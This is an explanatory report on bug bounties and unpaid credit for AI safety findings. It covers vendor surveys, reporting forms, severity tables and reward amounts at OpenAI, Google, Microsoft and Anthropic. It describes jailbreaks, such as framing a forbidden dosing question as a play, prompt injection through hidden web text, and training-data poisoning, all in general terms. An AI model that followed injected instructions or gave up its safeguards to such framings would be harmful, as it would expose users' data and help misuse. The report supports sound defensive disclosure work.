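# Informal recognition and paid bug bounties for AI model safety findings

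## What is an AI safety finding, and who accepts reports of one?

In an AI bug bounty programme, the developer of a model or product pays outsiders who find problems in it and report them under published or shared rules. With informal recognition, the developer does not pay reporters but may thank them, credit them in public, add them to a list of contributors, or send them a gift. Software companies have long used both practices to learn about security holes. AI developers have since extended them to cases where the model itself produces something harmful without anyone breaking into a system. It is still unclear whether paying for these reports achieves anything that thanking the reporters would not, and much of the evidence comes from ordinary software security.

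### Flaws, safety findings and jailbreaks

The broadest word for a reportable problem is "flaw". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. When a flaw causes harm, loss or a breach of policy in the real world, they call that an incident. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals call them a "vulnerability", which accounts for some of the confusion when the two groups discuss an AI system.

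A safety finding is a reproducible report that an AI model or product can cause or assist harm, whether or not the problem is also a security vulnerability. Suppose a customer of a pharmacy chain is using the chatbot on its website and notices that changing a digit in the web address of a saved conversation opens somebody else's conversation. That is a security bug, and an engineer can reproduce it, add the missing access check and confirm that the fix works. Another customer notices that the chatbot, which its developer trained to refuse questions about doubling a prescribed dose, answers them when they are written as lines in a play. That is a safety finding. The code runs as its programmers intended, and the fault is in behaviour that the model learned from data. The play may work only on some tries, and retraining the model or adding a filter may stop it but leave many other phrasings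 that still work.

The play is also a small jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its developer used training or filters to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Some reports, such as those of prompt injection, describe both a security bug and a safety finding. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them, perhaps by sending the user's files to a stranger. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe two views of such cases. On one view, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. On the other view, AI problems are special because they exploit rules that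 a system inferred from data and because they fall outside the threats that security teams normally plan for.

The definition affects which reports a company pays for. A company that takes the first view can simply add its chatbot to the list of products in an existing bounty. It will then pay for a report of the leaked conversation and very likely reject one of the play, which leaks nothing and affects only the person who typed it.

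### The range of arrangements

Developers meet reports of flaws in several ways, and the differences lie in how much they commit to beforehand.

| Arrangement | What the developer commits to in advance | What the reporter can expect |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Nothing | A reply only by luck |
| Contact address | An email address or a few lines of text | Somebody to write to, without rules or promises |
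| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Rules and a way to submit | Often public credit and some legal protection, but no money |
| Discretionary gift | No price | A present or payment, if the developer decides on one |
| Tiered public bounty | Rules, with a price for each band of severity | Cash for a valid report |
| Private prize challenge | Rules that invited researchers can see | A prize for a defined feat, such as a universal jailbreak |

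A company may run both a tiered bounty for security bugs and an unpaid inbox for reports about anything its models write, so the same person could be paid for one report and only thanked for the next.

The difference between the two reports is scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw for which a programme accepts or pays for reports. Programmes then triage the reports they receive, which means reading, reproducing, de-duplicating and rating them. Triage is difficult for AI findings even when the report is honest and clear. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name gives them only part of the information they need. Claude, Anthropic's model, exists in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a problem, the developer needs to know which of these the reporter was using,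 and where, since local law may matter. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

### How many AI companies accept reports

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, surveyed which arrangements AI companies have in place. Because many firms call themselves AI companies with little justification, the team started from product lists in nine AI categories that Gartner, a market-research firm, publishes for corporate buyers. Combining products from the same firm left 264 vendors, including makers of foundation models (the large general models on which others build), sellers of AI apps, and data-science platforms. The team looked for each vendor's reporting policy in security.txt files (a standard way for a website to list its security contact), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd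 and Huntr, in ordinary search results, and finally on the vendor's own site.

They found a reporting channel at 168 vendors. They classed a policy as a bounty if it offered money, as a disclosure programme if it had scope and rules but no money, and as a security contact if it gave only an address and a few lines of text. They then split the policies by subheading and sorted the pieces into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, using an extended version of a scheme from earlier research on bounty rules.

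The policies of 48 vendors mentioned AI problems explicitly, and the researchers read these more closely. Keyword searches produced 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded a random 100 of them and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816). The first author then coded the rest. The researchers also used archived versions of the same vendors' policies to trace changes up to August 2025.

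Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no reporting channel, and another 21 (about 8%) gave only a contact address. Around 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 40% ran a bounty, which ten vendors kept private. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues suggest that many vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security processes.

The 64% of vendors with a channel overstates how many accept safety findings, because most of those channels exist for security bugs. In the survey, only 5% of vendors treat content-safety problems, such as toxic or false output, as in scope, so the customer with the play would find far fewer vendors to report to than the customer with the web address. Yet content-safety problems make up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that the team examined. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably inflates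 the share of misinformation.

The 18% figure errs in the other direction, because a policy that never mentions AI may still cover it. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent, including the AI code editor company Cursor, but Cursor has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Another 49 of the silent vendors use bounty platforms whose submission forms now include categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can file such a report without knowing whether anyone will accept it.

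The survey calls 46 of the remaining vendors proactive and 103 restrictive. The restrictive group consists of the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports. Among the proactive vendors, nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 include AI in their ordinary rules, usually as a list with little explanation, and eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. These counts imply that 53 vendors mention AI (46 plus seven), but the team gives 48 elsewhere. The difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

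Disclosure practices also differ widely by kind of company. Only 8% of model providers had no disclosure mechanism, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no disclosure mechanism. Piao and colleagues think attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the omission less serious than it looks. Apps built on another company's model are a harder case, because the flaw may be in the model, the reporter may not know whose model it is, and the app's maker may be unable to fix the flaw.

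All these numbers come from what companies publish. The team did not test how companies treat an actual report, and a private programme may well cover things that outsiders cannot see. The survey is also partly out of date. It placed OpenAI among the eight vendors with a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues, but OpenAI has since started to pay for some of these.

### Finding the right recipient

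Both developers and outside organisations accept reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, some run by developers and others by organisations that accept reports of flaws in anyone's system. The second group includes CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities; CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency; and the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about what makes a good reporting form.

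Many AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The systems have little in common. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, and that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Recipients do not by default pass reports on to other affected companies, so a person whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each of them in a different format. Longpre and colleagues partly blame this confusion for the number of jailbreaks that people post on social media instead of reporting. They propose a single open-source form that can send one report to several developers and registers. This would make reporting easier for outsiders, but it leaves open what, if anything, they get in return.

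### How rewards for AI findings came about

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether existing vulnerability bounties were likely to extend to AI, and whether people should expect or encourage vendors to pay for AI-specific exploits. They also asked whether governments or charities might pay where a vendor would not, for example for open-source software that has no owner with a budget. By 2020, AI developers were being advised to pilot "bias and safety bounties", which might pay for information even where no fix was ready. In July 2021, Twitter offered bounties for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) cites this example in support of rewards for outside research on bias and safety. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*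 (2023), a report on an expert workshop, AI bounties up to that time had largely dealt with fairness and algorithmic bias. Several workshop participants thought companies had a reason to hold back, because AI vulnerabilities attract so much attention that a company may prefer not to learn of its own.

OpenAI opened a bounty program in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that the program covered matters such as authentication, payments and programming interfaces, but excluded incorrect or malicious content, which is what a jailbreak produces. OpenAI argued, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is a fair description of the engineering but a weaker reason not to pay, since a developer that cannot fix a problem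 may still want to know its extent.

Three months later the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the fourth commitment, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly report weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors", or to add their AI systems to the bug bounties they already ran. A company could meet the second option by adding its chatbot to a security bounty and continuing to reject jailbreak reports. The promise also applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market, and it set no amounts or deadlines.

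Companies changed their policies afterwards. Piao and colleagues found seven that revised their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024, thirteen of which added AI vulnerabilities to what they accept. Some began offering bounties for reports of bias or misuse of generated content, and Anthropic widened its bounty to cover the safeguards on its models. It is hard to tell how much of this the White House commitments caused. Three of the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports mention following such public frameworks, but the many new chatbots released after late 2022 would also have given companies reason to revise their policies.

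OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The programme accepts reports of issues that pose meaningful abuse and safety risks even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, its scope includes prompt injection by third parties and data theft through AI agents. It runs alongside OpenAI's older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by the time the new programme launched.

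### What the European code of practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers those providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code mentions bounties and reporting channels in two places, neither of which requires signatories to pay for a safety finding.

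The first place concerns monitoring after release. Signatories must gather information about what their model does in use, and the code gives eleven examples of how to do so, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, user feedback and research partnerships. Signatories must take the examples into account but do not have to adopt any particular one. The code is firmer about outside evaluation. Signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe.

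The second place concerns security in the narrow sense of protecting a model from theft and unauthorised access. The code lists competitive bug bounties for systems that face the public internet, "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", and secure channels through which third parties can report security issues. The qualifier applies only to the bounties, so the channels are a firmer expectation. A signatory may replace either one with another measure that achieves the same objective. The list is not about jailbreaks that extract dangerous advice from a model without breaching the company's network.

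The experts who led the drafting of these provisions assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Those providers make the most advanced models, and nearly every such company in the Edinburgh survey already had some way to receive a report.

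## What does a reporter get when the reward is credit and not money?

Suppose the pharmacy customer who used a play to get dosing advice out of a chatbot decides to report it, and the developer does not pay for jailbreaks. She sends an email or fills in a form describing what she typed and how the chatbot answered. Somebody at the company confirms receipt, tries to get the same answer, and decides whether to change anything. If the company publishes a notice about the problem, it may include her name. The company could also add her to a public list of contributors or send her a T-shirt. She may well hear nothing more.

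### From report to credit

Even sending the report can be confusing, because Anthropic gives outsiders at least three ways to report a jailbreak. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists the company's user-safety email address for reports. The May 2026 rules of its paid bounty give a different address, named after the model bug bounty. A help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), links to a separate form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. The same team may read all of these reports, but a reporter cannot tell that from the instructions.

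Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims for the same in its policy on CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues surveyed AI vendors and found a section on response times or similar commitments in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of those that do not. These commitments ranged from a fixed 90 days to a promise to reply "as soon as possible".

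After receiving a report, a company's next step for most security bugs is to fix them, but it may only note a jailbreak for a future round of training. In its security bounty terms as of November 2025, OpenAI asked people to report model safety issues on a separate feedback form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

Without a clear fix, it is also hard to decide who deserves credit. Under the same terms, OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique vulnerability if the report leads to a change in code or configuration. That rule works for a missing access check, but if a developer retrains a model on thousands of examples and the attack stops working, nobody can easily say whose report was responsible.

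It is also unclear what would make a jailbreak unique. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system, and suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Two jailbreaks written as plays, with different characters but the same dosing question, would then probably count as one finding, and only the first person to report it would get credit.

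### What developers promise

Large developers offer different kinds of credit and attach different conditions. Google keeps a public ranking of people who report flaws to it, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly promise to name reporters in whatever they publish about a flaw.

| Developer and document | Credit offered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosure policy, February 2025 | Name and contribution in a public disclosure | The reporter agrees, and Anthropic chooses to publish |
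| Anthropic, bounty rules, May 2026 | Name and contribution in a public disclosure | The reporter agrees |
| OpenAI, security bounty terms, November 2025 | Acknowledgement and credit | First report of a unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change |
| OpenAI, CVE policy, November 2025 | Name, alias or affiliation in an advisory, in release notes and on the CVE page | The reporter asks for it |
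| Google, reward rules, February 2025 | A place on the public leaderboard | Google files an internal security bug, and the reporter has a public profile |

None of these promises clearly covers the pharmacy customer. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks in both its documents. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email, but its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models and the content of their answers, so the promises of credit and a quick reply may not apply to her. Google, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

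Reporters also can't be credited in an advisory if the company doesn't publish one. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic decides whether to disclose anything. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers, so someone who finds a serious server flaw may have no CVE page to point to. A system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model, would be a natural place to thank people for safety findings, but neither company commits to doing so in the documents discussed here.

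Google credits reporters even without an advisory. It ranks its honourable mentions by each person's number of valid reports, the share of their reports that were valid, and the severity of the problems, so a long record of careful work counts for more than one lucky find. People whose employers dislike their research can keep their profiles private and still collect a reward.

Google pays $100 to $500 for a report of wrong documentation that is likely to leave users insecure, but gives only a hall-of-fame credit if the mistake is less serious. It also lists free merchandise as a possible extra, but says only that "It's a mystery how to receive this upgrade." OpenAI's nearest equivalent for safety work is a possible reward for academic research on model safety, in what it calls "very limited cases". It invites researchers to email their papers for consideration but gives no amounts or criteria,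 so nobody could sensibly plan a project around the reward.

### Why people report without pay

The most obvious benefit is reputation. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether someone is good at breaking AI systems, and public credit from the company whose system they broke is fairly convincing evidence. A student or self-taught tester may need that evidence more than an established researcher does.

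Such a credit may also help someone get a job. The contact file that companies can post on their websites for security researchers has an optional line for vacancies. In a copy from April 2025, OpenAI's file links to both its bounty's hall of fame and its security openings. Anthropic's file links to its careers page. The companies evidently regard people who report flaws as possible recruits, although the links don't show how many they hire.

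Academics can also turn a finding into a paper. The right to publish may matter more to them than a modest payment, and a long delay can hurt them if another group publishes first. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the company's position as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice and time to fix the problem, and it comments on drafts that researchers choose to share. Anthropic asks people to wait for its written notice before they disclose a vulnerability, but says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. OpenAI aims to give permission to disclose within 90 days of receiving a report to its security bounty.

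Other people just want the company to fix the flaw. Somebody who uses a chatbot at work, or whose child uses it, benefits from the fix even if nobody knows who asked for it. These people may report the flaw privately or post about it publicly, depending on which seems more likely to get results. Earlier research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that, in ordinary software security, third-party disclosure made companies release patches much faster. The same pressure may work less well for a jailbreak, because if the developer has no quick fix, a public post mainly gives other people a working method.

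Some reporters do not want the money even when a company offers it. Google lets reporters give their reward to an established charity and, at its discretion, doubles the donation. This suggests that enough reporters have wanted this option for Google to make a rule, but it is weak evidence of how most reporters think. Halls of fame and job links are similarly weak evidence because they reflect what companies believe will attract people.

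### Where credit falls short

Credit is a reasonable reward for the pharmacy customer, who found the problem by accident and needed perhaps ten minutes to write it up. It is a much worse reward for a freelance tester who spends three weeks building a universal jailbreak, checking that it works across many forbidden requests, and writing instructions that someone else can follow. She needs income from those three weeks, and being named in an advisory doesn't provide it.

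A reporter who is offered only credit could also spend her time on paid work. In November 2025, OpenAI advertised up to $6,500 for a typical security vulnerability and nothing for a jailbreak. A tester who can find both has a clear financial reason to look for security vulnerabilities, such as leaked conversations. Unpaid programmes for safety findings are therefore likely to rely on people with salaries from elsewhere, such as academics, and on users who come across a problem by chance. This is an inference from the prices, since the Edinburgh survey did not include interviews with reporters. The survey does recommend that vendors with unpaid disclosure programmes consider compensating researchers for their time.

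Even people who only want recognition may not get it. Piao and colleagues write that Boucher and colleagues found that a single invisible change in how text is encoded could disrupt commercial language systems. They reported this to the vendors but received little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time. In earlier studies, people who hunt for ordinary security bugs were frustrated by slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Academic researchers have met inconsistent procedures and sometimes hostility.

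Cash programmes have these problems too, but a paid reporter can at least cite a published price in a dispute. Someone working for credit has little basis for a complaint if the advisory never appears. In some private programmes, a confidentiality agreement rules out public credit altogether.

### Vendors that accept AI reports but do not pay

The Edinburgh survey calls the eight companies with a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues "back-channel" vendors. These companies, which include OpenAI, Dropbox, Cohere, Canva and GitHub, generally do not regard AI issues as security vulnerabilities. The browser maker Brave said that "AI misuse" and "issues with models" were not valid under its policy.

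The alternative channel might be an online form, a button inside the product, or a dedicated email address. Sometimes the vendor only told people to report the issue to the AI developer's team.

Piao and colleagues ask who reads the reports. They suggest, in what they call a provocative simplification, that software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists receive the AI ones, but they leave the question to future research. The answer could affect whether reporters get credit as well as how bugs get fixed, because security teams are used to naming outsiders in advisories and teams that train models may not be.

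Only eight of the 264 vendors in the survey are back-channel vendors, but unpaid routes for reporting jailbreaks are more common than that. Only 11 vendors took an explicit position on jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them from their programmes. Anthropic is not counted as a back-channel vendor, because it encourages AI reports and runs a separate bounty for some of them. But someone who reports an ordinary jailbreak to Anthropic also does so by email, with no promise of payment.

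OpenAI's newer safety bounty changes little for jailbreaks because it excludes them. The company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. It may also pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. The pharmacy play might lead directly to user harm but lack a clear remedy.

### Channels that researchers do not know about

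An unpaid channel depends on reporters' goodwill, which they quickly lose when they cannot find the right form. Many of the AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues were unaware of the existing channels or did not know which one applied to which flaw. Even fewer knew about CERT and CISA, which are better known among software security experts. The team does not give a count, so "many" could mean a third of the researchers or nearly all of them.

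Developers cause some of the confusion because they often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Researchers also wanted to know whether they could remain anonymous, whether they could publish later, and whether the recipient would tell other affected companies. A reporter who wants credit needs to know whether they can publish before they send anything. Of the 12 reporting systems the team compared, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations.

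Not knowing where to report is probably only part of the reason many jailbreaks end up on social media. Social media may also give credit better. Someone who posts a jailbreak there can reach thousands of readers the same day, under a name they choose, without waiting for a company to reproduce the problem or decide whether it is a duplicate. A clearer reporting form would help people who wanted to report privately and did not know how, but it would do less for those who wanted an audience unless the developer also thanked them promptly and in public.

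A developer also needs to know whether a jailbreak is already circulating, because that changes how urgently it must act. Organisations that receive reports told the team this was critical for setting priorities. Of the existing forms, only CERT's and Google's include a question about it.

Longpre and colleagues try to address several of these problems with FLARE-AI, their proposed common form. It comes with a sortable list of 15 reporting systems and an explanation of when to use each. Reporters can include their contact details for follow-up or leave them out. The security researchers the team consulted particularly wanted a simple form, because they feared that too many compulsory questions would put people off. The final version has six required fields. In trials, researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which helped the team correct confusing questions.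 The trials did not test whether more people would report flaws or stop posting them online.

### Unpaid programmes outside AI

Ordinary software security has relied on unpaid reporting for much longer. Longpre and colleagues note that the United States requires civilian government agencies and federal IT contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on software manufacturers. These policies need not include payment, so governments evidently think an open reporting channel is useful even without it.

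The added benefit of paying reporters is less clear. Earlier research cited by Piao and colleagues found that bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than in-house security work. Those results concern security bugs, which a company can usually confirm and fix. They may not apply to jailbreaks, which are easier to produce in large numbers and harder to tell apart.

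The US Department of Defense has run both an unpaid disclosure programme and paid rounds called Hack the Pentagon. Comparing their report counts would not isolate the effect of payment, because the targets and the reporters differ. A paid round might produce more reports per week because its targets were easier or its testers more experienced. Comparisons between Wooyun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws, and HackerOne have the same weakness.

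A fairer test would change only the payment, with the same company and products. Anthropic came fairly close to this on 7 May 2026, when it closed its unpaid programme for security vulnerabilities and sent reporters to its paid bounty, as it announced on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). The list of excluded flaws stayed almost the same. The open-source project curl did the opposite and stopped paying reporters.

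Comparing report counts from before and after such a change would be more informative than comparing two organisations, although growth in a company's products or in the use of AI to write reports could still distort the counts. Anthropic's counts would also leave out jailbreaks, because both programmes excluded them.

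## How does a bounty with severity tiers decide what to pay?

Most companies that pay for reports use severity tiers, such as low, medium, high and critical, each with its own payment amount or range. Staff first check that the report is in scope, reproduce the problem and look for earlier reports of it. They then rate its severity, look up the payment for that tier and, in some programmes, add a bonus.

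Software companies developed this procedure for ordinary security bugs, which an engineer can often trigger every time. It fits AI models less well because their answers to the same prompt can vary.

### Four current programmes

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays mainly for ways to turn an AI agent against its user, and SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its older security bounty. Google has had a separate reward programme for AI products since October 2025, and SecurityWeek listed its main rewards. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

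| Programme and date | What it mainly pays for | Top reward | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | $7,500 (reported) | An attack that hijacks an agent through outside text must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | $30,000 for critical findings, $100,000 for exceptional ones, about $172,000 with bonuses | Well-documented reports earn more |
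| Google AI reward programme, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, phishing, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The price depends on the product |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty, April 2026 | Security flaws in consumer Copilot | $30,000, but $8,000 for manipulating a model's answers | A prompt injection must affect the security of someone other than the attacker |

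Microsoft's and Google's top rewards are similar in size but cover different kinds of flaws. Microsoft offers $30,000 for flaws such as code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's own code. These are ordinary security bugs that happen to be in an AI product. Google's programme covers only flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google's $20,000 reward is therefore for an AI flaw, and is more comparable to Microsoft's $8,000 reward.

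### From submission to confirmed finding

Staff first check whether a report is in scope, because the reporter may have picked the wrong programme. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage safety reports together and move them between the safety and security bounties where necessary. A flaw that lets users open data they don't have permission to see belongs in the security bounty, while hidden text on a web page that tricks someone's agent into sending out the same data belongs in the safety bounty.

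Microsoft tells people to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. It also may not pay for a category of vulnerability if it is already looking into broad mitigations for it. That makes sense, because Microsoft could otherwise end up paying for many examples of a problem it already understands. But a tester usually can't know what Microsoft is working on, and could spend a week on an attack before learning that it will earn nothing.

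Testers must also use a personal Copilot account. Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version in its office software, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. It offered the same $250 to $30,000 range, but only to participants in a live hacking event.

Next, staff try to reproduce the problem. Microsoft requires it to occur on the latest version of the product and asks for the conversation ID, which a tester can get by typing a short command into the chat. For reports of an attacker's text hijacking a victim's agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

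This threshold is convenient for triage staff. If an attack works half the time and the tries are independent, five tries have a 97% chance of at least one success. If it works one time in ten, that chance is only 41%, and staff may wrongly conclude that the reporter made it up.

The 50% threshold is much less convincing as a measure of danger. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 1,000 people can expect about 100 victims if the attack works one time in ten. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high for this sort of reason. It also quotes a more lenient rule from OpenAI's programme, which accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is still high impact and the researcher can show that it was not a fluke. It is unclear how much discretion this gives a reviewer faced with a serious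 attack that works 30% of the time.

A success rate is also hard to check with only a few tries. An attack that works 40% of the time should fail OpenAI's test, but it has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten independent tries. With twenty tries, the chance of a wrong pass falls to about 24%. A careful tester would therefore report the number of successes and tries, along with the model and settings.

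After reproducing a report, a programme checks whether it is a duplicate. Programmes generally pay nothing for a problem they already know about, and Google (2023) applied this rule to AI reports from the start. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that there are now 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long because people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. These figures cover vulnerability reports in general, so they don't show how many AI safety findings are duplicates.

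Google will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 onward that earn at least $10,000 in its main reward programme. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Testers will be able to see what a valuable report looks like, but too late to avoid duplicating a report that is still open.

### Rating severity

Severity combines how much harm a flaw could do with how likely that harm is. Piao and colleagues found that four of the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports have a severity framework specifically for AI. Google, for example, assesses impact and probability separately and explains how it calculates each. Meta reduces a payout if, for example, the exposed data was open to scraping by design.

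Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI systems. In the November 2024 version, which the company has since changed, a prompt injection was critical if it let an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the victim had to click on something, the rating dropped to important, the next tier down. Microsoft gave no severity rating if the attacker could only influence what the model wrote. It called this a content-related issue and assessed it separately under its responsible AI principles.

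The table treats other attacks in much the same way:

- **Poisoning a model's training data** was critical if the model made decisions about other people or showed them its output, but low if only the attacker saw the result.
- **Working out whether a record was in the training data** was moderate if the data were confidential, while reconstructing the record itself was important.
- **Copying a model through its answers** was critical if its design or weights (the numbers it learned in training) were confidential, and low if they were public.
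- **Extracting the system prompt**, the developer's standing instructions to the model, was out of scope.

Staff can apply most of these rules without judging the model's text. They need to know whose data leaked, how confidential it was and whether the victim had to do anything. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, poisoned training data similarly qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

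A jailbreak is much harder to rate. The person typing is usually the attacker, so the attack may not affect any other user's account or data. If the model helps someone make a poison, the victim may never have used the model, and a severity table based on harm to other users has no obvious category for that harm.

Likelihood is hard to estimate because it depends on more than the success rate of a single try. Someone who wants forbidden instructions can keep trying, and a jailbreak that works 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of working at least once in 22 independent tries. A reviewer also has to guess how many people would want to use the jailbreak and whether they would succeed with what the model told them. The developer may also have updated the model since the tester measured the success rate.

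Impact depends on what the user could have found without the model. One way to write this is:

added harm = probability of successful misuse × (harm with the model's help − harm possible without it)

If the first page of search results contains the same instructions, the difference in brackets is close to zero. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine. Google's 2023 rules were broader and excluded potentially harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source code that existing scanners could detect.

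These exclusions are sensible for a question with a short answer. They are harder to apply when the facts are online but scattered across dozens of technical papers, and the model selects the right ones and corrects the user's mistakes. To measure how much the model helps, a company might need experts to compare people working with and without it. The company can't do that for every report it receives. Excluding the whole category takes far less work, but the company will then reject some serious findings along with the trivial ones.

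### From severity to price

Microsoft sets each Copilot bounty according to the type of vulnerability, its severity and the quality of the report. The payments for "inference manipulation", the category that contained prompt injection in the 2024 severity table, are as follows.

| Report quality | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
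| Medium | $5,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $0 |
| Low | $2,000 | $1,250 | $250 | $0 |

Microsoft pays twice as much for a well-written report of a flaw rated important as for a poor report of one rated critical. If a submission fits several categories, Microsoft pays the single highest award. It can also pay more than the table lists, or reject a report, at its sole discretion. A reporter who gets no money may still get public acknowledgement if the report leads to a fix.

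Google's payouts depend more on the product. Its flagship tier includes AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. A researcher can earn $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data there, and $15,000 for the same kind of attack on a standard product such as AI Studio. Phishing and model theft pay up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. A stolen model may have cost far more than that to train, which suggests that the tiers don't simply follow the value of what an attacker could take.

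In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum payment in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). In November 2026, it kept that base maximum but raised the ordinary tiers, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average.

OpenAI also introduced bonuses that multiply the base amount. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the calculation behind the largest figure. An exceptional finding starts at $100,000. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is high quality, which brings it to $149,500 when both apply. A final loyalty bonus depends on which of five tiers the researcher has reached. The stated total of $171,925 implies that the top tier adds another 15%.

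The same multipliers explain a more modest example. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that the reward for a flaw allowing someone to take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 with all three bonuses at their maximum. A newcomer who writes an equally good report about an older feature would get $34,500, which is over five times the old reward, compared with about eight times in OpenAI's example.

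OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Without such a promise, researchers who had heard rumours of an increase would have had a reason to hold back their findings.

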